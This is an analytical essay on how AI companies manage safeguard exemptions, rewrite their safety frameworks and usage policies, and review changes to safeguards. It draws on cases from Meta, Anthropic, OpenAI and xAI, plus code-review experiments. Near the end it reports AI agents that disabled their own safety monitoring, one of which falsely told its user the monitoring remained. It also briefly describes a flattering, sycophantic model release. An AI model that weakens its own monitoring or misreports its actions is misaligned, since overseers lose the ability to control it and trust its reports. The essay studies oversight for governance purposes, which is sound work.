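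Facebook had told the Oversight Board, the independent body it set up to review its content decisions, that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions". It later admitted that it should not have said this. The description had some basis, because the program's 5.8 million accounts were only about 0.2% of Facebook's monthly users. But like e in the formula, that small share doesn't measure what the exempt accounts could do.

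The Board published its findings in December 2022 in a policy advisory opinion, *Meta's cross-check program*, after Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta claimed was its purpose. Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a listed user's post, and the post usually stayed visible in the meantime. Meta also hadn't tracked whether the extra review led to more accurate decisions, so it couldn't show that the exemption achieved its stated purpose.

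The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to hide posts that looked seriously harmful while reviewing them, publish criteria for joining the lists, and audit the lists regularly. It said that commercially important users who often broke the rules should lose their protection, and that the people choosing whom to protect should be independent of the teams that manage relations with governments and business partners. It also asked Meta to publicly mark the protected accounts of officials, businesses and other users.

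In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 11 of the recommendations fully and 15 in part. It rejected publicly marking the accounts, arguing that this could make them targets. That concern also applies to some extent to AI companies, because an exempt customer's API key is valuable. But Facebook's exempt accounts posted publicly, so users and journalists could see when their posts broke the rules. An exempt AI customer gets its answers in private, which makes outsiders far less likely to notice the exemption.

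### Government customers

Anthropic announced its first exceptions for governments in *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024). Its contracts with selected agencies could permit legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to identify covert influence campaigns or combat human trafficking. Those agencies were still bound by the usage policy's restrictions on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking. The exceptions change what the policy allows for one class of customer, in contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

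In 2025 Anthropic also changed the models themselves. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions that refuse less when they handle classified information. Intelligence analysts work with secret documents all day, so a model that refused to handle them would be useless to them. But in its cyber programme, Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

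Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how far such exceptions should go. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

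In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

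The government's argument deserves to be taken seriously because the same power that lets a vendor loosen a classifier for one customer lets it tighten the classifier for another. The vendor, or a disloyal employee there, could also edit a system prompt or retrain a model that soldiers rely on. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and courts should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or surveillance tool are acceptable, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto.

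On the other side, suppliers often attach conditions to what they sell, and a customer who dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. Existing law may also permit kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered because such surveillance was impractical before AI. If a company that insists on limits risks losing government business, its competitors have a reason to grant exemptions quietly. Forethought is still right that a government cannot unilaterally rewrite a vendor's terms of service, but the case shows how hard it can press the vendor to do so.

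The security argument is weaker as a case against restrictions on use, because a vendor that imposed none would have the same ability to alter its models, as long as it supplied the updates. The argument more directly supports giving the customer control over updates, meaning the right to test each version before accepting it and to keep running the old one. If the Pentagon ran a fixed copy that Anthropic could neither change nor observe, Anthropic couldn't secretly weaken it, but it also couldn't detect misuse or switch a safeguard back on. Protection against misuse would depend on the military's own overseers and on Congress and the courts.

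### Registers, owners and end dates

OpenAI already asks some exempt customers for controls that would also suit the management of its own exemption list. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to attest to periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles and a named person who oversees use of the programme. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and tell OpenAI if the information in their application changes.

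The vendor's equivalent would start with a register of exemptions. Each entry would give the account, the safeguards the account skips, the reason, the evidence, the approver, the monitoring that replaces the block and an end date. Facebook's scattered lists show why all exemptions should be in one register. It should also cover the company's own staff, since Anthropic recommends that developers of very advanced AI account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products.

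A register of exemptions is useful mainly when someone compares it with the live configuration. If an account skips a classifier and has no entry in the register, someone has either made an error or breached procedure, and security staff can investigate. To avoid this, an insider has to record the exemption with a reason that others can read. The reason may be false, but a later reviewer can check it.

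Every exemption needs a named owner who is accountable for it. The employee who manages the customer's account is a poor choice, because this person may lose a sale if the exemption ends. The Oversight Board's recommendation to keep relationship managers out of such decisions applies here with little change.

End dates help remove exemptions that are no longer needed. Suppose a company grants ten exemptions a month and never removes any. After five years it has 600. If each exemption lapses after a year unless renewed, and staff renew half of those due to expire, the company has about 230. If they renew 90%, it has about 490. End dates therefore achieve little when renewal is a formality, and the renewal rate is a good indicator of whether staff are actually reviewing exemptions.

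Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time, but that relies on somebody noticing a problem, whereas an exemption with an end date lapses if nobody acts. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers, it moved members of an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, into the most permissive one without requiring reapproval for current models. This spared established defenders an interruption, but Anthropic missed a chance to check whether each of them still needed the access.

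Renewal is more informative if someone other than the original approver decides, because the original approver has a reason to defend the earlier judgement, and a corrupt approver has a stronger one. This takes more of reviewers' time, which is already short. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. A company could limit the extra work by renewing low-risk exemptions automatically after a quick check and assigning a new reviewer only to those that remove several protections.

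The last remedy is for companies to publish how many accounts each class contains, how many exemptions they granted, renewed and withdrew, and how often they found misuse. OpenAI has released parts of this. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The next day, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organizations taking part. Meta's worry about creating targets applies to publishing names but hardly to publishing totals. Anthropic redacts sensitive details about the organizations it works with from its Risk Reports, but it could still publish totals by class.

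Counts of exemptions would have shown the growth of cross-check years before a journalist reported it. They would not expose a single exemption granted to an associate, because the total might rise by dozens that month anyway. An auditor with access to the register has a better chance of finding it, but not by sampling at random, since a sample of 50 from 1,000 exemptions has only a 5% chance of including it. The auditor would do better to start with the accounts that are exempt from both blocking and data retention, because misuse there would leave the least evidence.

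## What happens when a company rewrites its published safety rules?

An exemption can stay private for years, but when a company rewrites its published safety framework or usage policy, outsiders may have read and saved the old version. Staff, board members and journalists judge later decisions by the new version, so narrowing a rule lets the company do things that would previously have breached it.

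Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is useful to study because the company keeps old versions online and ends the current one with a changelog. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The newest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

### The amendment clause

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board votes on them. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog.

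The clause lets the board veto changes but requires it only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It sets no notice period. Anthropic announced version 3.0, the policy's biggest rewrite so far, on the day it took effect, so the public had no chance to object beforehand. Because the clause is part of the policy it governs, the same people could amend it in the same way.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy and makes judgement calls about what it means. A lenient reading of a requirement can have the same effect as an amendment without appearing in the changelog. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could confirm that the board had approved a revision, but it isn't their job to judge whether the revision was wise.

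### Insiders and the ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to activate a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard that protects a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. On May 14, version 2.2 of the company's safety policy shortened the list of thieves this standard had to stop.

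Before version 2.2, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days after the change.

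The company explained in the changelog that it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. It was also worried about AI that automates research, but there it feared sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft.

The argument about large numbers is incomplete, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely, but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause. Anthropic could have argued more strongly that it was unable to protect against the most sophisticated insiders. Leading developers admit that they can't yet do this, so promising it might have given false assurance. Instead, Anthropic wrote that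 the risk did not warrant this protection.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, soon objected that Anthropic had weakened its own safety requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

The revision may not have removed any actual controls. In October 2024 Anthropic had described plans to require several people to authorize access to model weights and to make that access temporary, and it may have kept all of these measures. But it could now drop any aimed at sophisticated insiders without falling below its own standard. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". That fairly describes the edit's length, which is a poor guide to how much the edit permits.

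### The end of the pause commitment

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It now separates protections it will maintain whatever its competitors do, such as ASL-3, from industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

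Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards planned for later levels. It said it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined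 the policy's intended spirit.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building highly capable AI but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

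The end of the pause commitment was easy to miss in the official record. In its changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement that never uses the word "pause". But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a separate post that the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause. Anthropic offers a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for every later version but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it dropped.

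Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had mitigated the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. However, Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, and it now covers similar topics in its regular Risk Reports.

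In an earlier, milder case, before version 2.0 was released in October 2024, Anthropic missed a three-month deadline for a round of model evaluations by three days. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing.

In all three cases, Anthropic relaxed a requirement around the time it became hard to meet. This doesn't establish bad faith, since a company learns how burdensome a requirement is mainly by trying to meet it. But the company also has the most to gain at that point from deciding that the requirement was a mistake, so a board should ask for the strongest evidence of that then.

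### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the details.

They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They doubted that the reaction would be the same if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report but justified deployment anyway.

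The old commitment was weaker than it looked, however. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than others, partly because of these exceptions and partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

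Version 3.0 still changed the default. Previously, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them only by invoking an exception, and it promised to press the US government for regulation if it did. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to make and defend a visible decision to operate with weaker safeguards.

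Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. Williams and Freund agreed that the company had failed to correct this impression, and said people might trust its new commitments less as a result. The same clause lets Anthropic revise its new promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return. Eleven companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the EU draw on them.

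Williams and Freund's argument in Anthropic's favour compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would have meant falling behind and losing influence over safety. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

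Their argument is persuasive if the company was going to break the promise anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether it was. The extra transparency also depends largely on Anthropic's own account. As Williams and Freund observed, the company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Smaller revisions since the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, tightening some requirements and loosening others.

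| Version | Change | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | Defines the automated research threshold as a doubling of the rate of AI progress | Settles an ambiguity in favour of the more demanding test, so the threshold is likely to apply later |
| 3.2 (April 29) | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Tighter |
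| 3.3 (May 26) | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Sends fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports | Tighter |

The 3.1 revision followed comments from readers. The earlier wording about compressing two years of AI progress into one could have referred to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had always meant capabilities. That threshold is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of AI improvement.

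Anthropic's two summaries of version 3.1 also differ. The changelog lists three changes, but the web page omits one of them, a change to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. According to the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define evaluations for the next safety level in advance. The web page's summary of that version omits this too.

Version 3.3 broadened the range of weapons covered by the weapons threshold but raised the level of help a model must be able to provide. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The threshold now covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but a model reaches it only if it can replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.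 Anthropic summarized the revision as a way to "better track the threat model of concern", without indicating that one requirement had loosened and the other had tightened.

The 200-employee rule in version 3.4 affects who can check the company from inside. Anthropic argued that some information is both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share with all of a growing staff. It still gives all regular-clearance employees a version with minimal redactions. The rule is a reasonable security measure, and 200 is a lot of people to mislead. But the minimum is fixed, so it would fall from 10% of a staff of 2,000 to 4% of a staff of 5,000. The policy also doesn't specify who chooses the 200, so managers could leave out the employees most likely to object.

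Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions go that far, and Anthropic relies on employees who have the unredacted report to raise concerns if they think so. After version 3.4, fewer people can compare the full report with the public one.

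Anthropic also reported several of these changes outside the changelog. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the thresholds and the scope of redactions. People who read the report for its risk assessment would therefore learn that the standards behind it had changed.

### Reaching the threshold for controls on the chief executive

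Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decided that if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant, this would not count as dramatic acceleration, because the trend might continue. A model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would still meet the threshold under a separate criterion.

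Anthropic recommends controls that bind even a company's chief executive once this threshold is reached. The narrower definition suits its purpose of catching the start of runaway AI progress, but it fits this recommendation less well, because an insider with very powerful internal tools could be dangerous whether or not the field as a whole was speeding up.

The new definition did not postpone the threshold for long. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the two statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and pointed out that both can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and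 the later one concerns the company's overall direction.

The independent evaluator METR had already questioned one of Anthropic's earlier judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based its review on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. The disagreement was about how Anthropic applied its rule, so comparing policy texts could not have revealed it.

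The November determination partly supports the case for version 3.0. Anthropic had complained that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, it did declare one crossed. But companies are also under pressure to be candid in a prospectus, and the declaration was easier to make because it required less of Anthropic.

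In particular, it did not oblige Anthropic to adopt controls on its chief executive, which remain only a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. Such logs could help a board discover that an executive had evaded a rule. To prevent the evasion, the board would also need controls that the executive couldn't override.

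### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made its safety rules conditional on competitors' actions before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025, it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

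The promised acknowledgement is valuable because it would give outsiders a date and a decision to examine. But OpenAI would still decide whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to its own, and commercial pressure might lead it to judge them harshly.

OpenAI published a list of what it had changed in the April revision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, compared the framework with the previous version and found that the list left out a reduced testing commitment. The 2023 version had committed OpenAI to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given further training for a particular purpose. The new version required such tests only if OpenAI was going to release the model's weights.

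OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Because fine-tuning can change a model this much, tests of an ordinary model can fail to predict how its fine-tuned versions will behave.

The omission may have been an oversight, and OpenAI could have kept testing fine-tuned models without committing to it. But people use a list of changes to avoid comparing two long documents, and this list would have misled anyone who relied on it. Adler's experience at the company made the omission easier to spot.

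In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again rewriting its framework, after its model Astra had neared a critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra rather than relaxing the requirement as it came due. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, the company said that Astra met the critical level and so needed stronger safeguards before release, and it linked to the April 2025 framework as its standard.

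### Usage policies

Customers get more warning than the general public. Anthropic announced a new usage policy on October 8, 2026, and it took effect five weeks later, on November 12. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the edits as clarifications of existing rules.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts for a marketing news site and found that Anthropic had substantially loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic removed a ban on using personal data to target individual voters. It also took automatically generated articles and other published content off its list of high-risk uses, so publishers no longer have to meet that list's requirements for human review and disclosure of AI use. But it added a section against fake accounts, fake reviews and networks of websites built to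 manipulate search engines and AI answers. It can now act against customers it only suspects of a violation, whereas the old policy referred to violations it had learned of.

The voter-targeting rule shows why reviewers should look back further than the previous version. In its 2025 *usage policy update*, Anthropic relaxed its blanket restrictions on political uses because they obstructed policy research and civic education. It kept the ban on voter and campaign targeting as part of its protection against misleading or invasive activity, but dropped that ban a year later. Each change looks moderate compared with the previous version, as did each of the four changes to the classifier threshold. The new policy took effect nine days after the US midterm elections, so the ban still applied to those campaigns.

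There are good arguments for the change. Campaigns have long sent different messages to different voters, and the new section still prohibits deception. The objection is that AI makes it easy to write a separate appeal for every voter, and opponents and journalists can't easily check messages that only one person sees.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) links to the previous version at the top, which makes the two easy to compare. Anthropic also edits the policy outside the annual cycle when a new danger appears. For example, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced tighter rules to keep Anthropic's models from finding new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography.

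Two older cases concern military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, as Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported within days. OpenAI had said the rewrite made the policy clearer. It still prohibited developing weapons, but explained that some national security work, such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency, fit its mission. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

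### Who noticed, and what companies restored

Greenblatt, Adler, Rijo and Biddle all worked outside the companies whose changes they publicized, and each could compare the new wording with the old because both had been published. The companies' own summaries were often too short or too favourable to replace the full texts. But the texts couldn't show whether a company had changed its actual safeguards. For example, nobody could tell from version 2.2 whether Anthropic had removed any controls on access to weights.

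None of the companies is known to have restored a rule after such criticism. Anthropic came closest to responding in version 3.1, where it stated, after readers had commented, that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. This confirmed a freedom it already had but didn't restore the commitment. Williams and Freund criticized the narrow conditions for outside reviews, and version 3.2 later gave the Trust the power to request them, but Anthropic didn't attribute the change to their criticism.

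Critics had little leverage because they had no vote, and they learned of changes to the safety frameworks only when those changes were in force or about to be. Anthropic's board could have rejected any of the company's revisions, and customers had five weeks to complain about the usage policy.

None of these cases is evidence of a power grab. The companies attributed the changes to competition, cost, security or customers' needs, and the looser rules gave more freedom to the company as a whole than to any one person in it. Anthropic's 2026 revisions also fall short of the sustained attack on oversight that Scheppele advised looking for. They let fewer employees see the full Risk Reports and ended the promise that would have constrained management most, but the board kept its veto over changes to the policy and the Trust gained powers.

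## Does internal review catch changes that weaken safeguards?

Internal reviewers see a change before outside critics do, but experiments on code review suggest that they miss many flaws on their own and find considerably more when told what to look for. Even a careful reviewer is of little use if the person requesting the change controls the reviewer's job or the evidence the reviewer sees.

### From request to later check

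NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53. It covers information systems in general, but several of its controls fit the steps a company would take before changing an AI safeguard. The manager's proposal to raise a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would pass through seven of these controls.

1. Request. The manager describes the change and the reason for it. Under CM-3, the control on configuration change, the organization must already have decided which types of change need the procedure, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*. If the company's list covers code but leaves out thresholds, the manager can make the edit alone without breaking a rule.
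2. Risk rating. Somebody decides how much scrutiny the change deserves. NIST's scheme rates whole systems. In the US Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025), CM-3 applies to moderate- and high-impact systems, while the controls on impact analysis and access also apply to low-impact ones. A company can rate individual changes in a similar way and ask for fewer approvals when the rating is low.
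3. Independent examination. CM-4 calls for an impact analysis, which includes working out how a change might affect existing controls and what new risks it creates, as Open Security Architecture explains. Here the reviewer would ask what kinds of harmful request score between 0.5 and 0.7, and whether another safeguard would stop them.
4. Testing. A stricter version of CM-4 adds a separate test environment, so that staff can try the new threshold before any customer is affected. The reviewer should add harmful requests to the manager's test.
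5. Approval. CM-3 requires a decision that explicitly considers the impact analysis, and a record of that decision. Many organizations give the job to a committee, which NIST calls a Configuration Control Board or Change Advisory Board, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. Separation of duties, control AC-5, stops the manager from approving the manager's own request.
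6. Release. CM-5 allows only qualified and authorized people to make changes, as STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* sets out. An older revision of CM-3 also described software that blocks a change until the necessary approvals arrive, according to Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*.
7. Later check. The company keeps records of its changes and monitors them. Somebody confirms that the live threshold really is 0.7 and looks at what has got through since.

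A company can complete all seven steps and still approve a harmful change. NIST requires someone to consider the change's impact, but it can't guarantee that the analysis is good. It also lets each organization decide how long to keep its records and how often to reconsider who may change live systems. An executive who sets those intervals can make the later check almost useless while fully complying.

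### Four cases at AI companies

The public record contains one clear case of a harmful change passing an AI company's review, and three of harmful changes made without approval from anyone authorized to give it.

| Case | Did it pass review? | Authorized? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | No, an employee acted alone | No | Users read the system prompt |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Early use after launch |
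| xAI, May 2025 | No, somebody circumvented review | No | Users saw strange answers |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | No, AI agents misread their instructions | No | OpenAI disclosed it |

In February 2025 an employee of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could read the prompt, and xAI reverted the change once they pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should. His conclusion is fair for the open prompt but not for change review, because one person had been able to alter a live product without a second opinion.

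On May 14 somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and it began answering unrelated questions with claims about a genocide of white South Africans. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and said it had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompts, which means that nothing at the release step reliably enforced that review. xAI promised more checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts. It did not say who had made the change or how.

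Neither edit weakened a safeguard against severe harm. The edits matter because companies also put safety instructions in system prompts, and an employee who can add a political instruction without anyone noticing could probably delete a safety instruction the same way.

The OpenAI case from April 2025 is the most useful for judging internal review, because the company followed its normal procedure. An update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had run automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users, and a trial with a small number of customers. Experts had also spent time talking to the model. The automated results generally looked good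 and the trial customers seemed to like the model, but some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease, and it decided to launch the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

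By the third day after the rollout began, the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollout was an authorized change that weakened a safeguard by mistake. Nobody had to defend removing the protection against sycophancy because nobody had asked to remove it.

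In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said this might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents had the access they needed, but no person had decided to reduce monitoring. A company that lets agents change its systems therefore needs a reviewer who compares the live configuration with what somebody approved, rather than relying on the agent's own report.

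None of these cases involves an insider who deliberately got a harmful change approved. That is weak evidence that such changes are rare, because a successful one would have a plausible justification and formal approval, and the company might never recognize it as an incident.

### How many flaws do reviewers find?

Researchers have repeatedly planted security flaws in code and measured how often reviewers notice them, but they have not run a comparable experiment on edits to AI safeguards. In an experiment published in 2013, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist. Reviewers seem to face the same tradeoff as classifiers, in that those who object more readily catch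 more harmful changes but also hold up more harmless ones.

What a reviewer finds depends heavily on what they are looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code containing two flaws. The code could write sensitive user data to a log file, and it protected passwords with an outdated method. Participants received no special instructions, an instruction to look for security problems, or that instruction and a checklist.

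| Instructions | Found the data leak | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The checklists made no significant difference, even though the tailored one had only seven items and covered both flaws. The simple instruction greatly improved detection. If reviewers worked independently, a company would need about four uninstructed reviewers to match one instructed reviewer's chance of finding the outdated method, and about 20 to match it for the data leak. Adding approvers is therefore much less efficient than telling one approver what to look for.

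Some participants who missed a flaw said security wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Several approvers of a threshold change could easily make the same assumption. In another experiment, with 124 freelance developers, *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* found that the developers paid attention to security intermittently, and that priming them to think of themselves in a particular role did not significantly change their reviews.

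Instructions help less when the danger is unfamiliar. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which 146 participants reviewed code with one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check user input. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The other was in a program for buying extra vacation days, which accepted negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus five days and receive money. Only 14 of 66 reviewers noticed that flaw.

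The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 participants who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the vacation flaw did. The remaining 60 missed their flaw again.

### Reviewing with AI, and reviewing AI's work

AI reviewers can read every change, but on the available evidence they are least reliable on the small edits that matter most here. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on 40 code changes that had each introduced a real vulnerability at Airbnb. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 52.5% of the vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 caught 32.5%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 caught 17.5%. With revised instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 57.5%, an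 improvement small enough to be due to chance.
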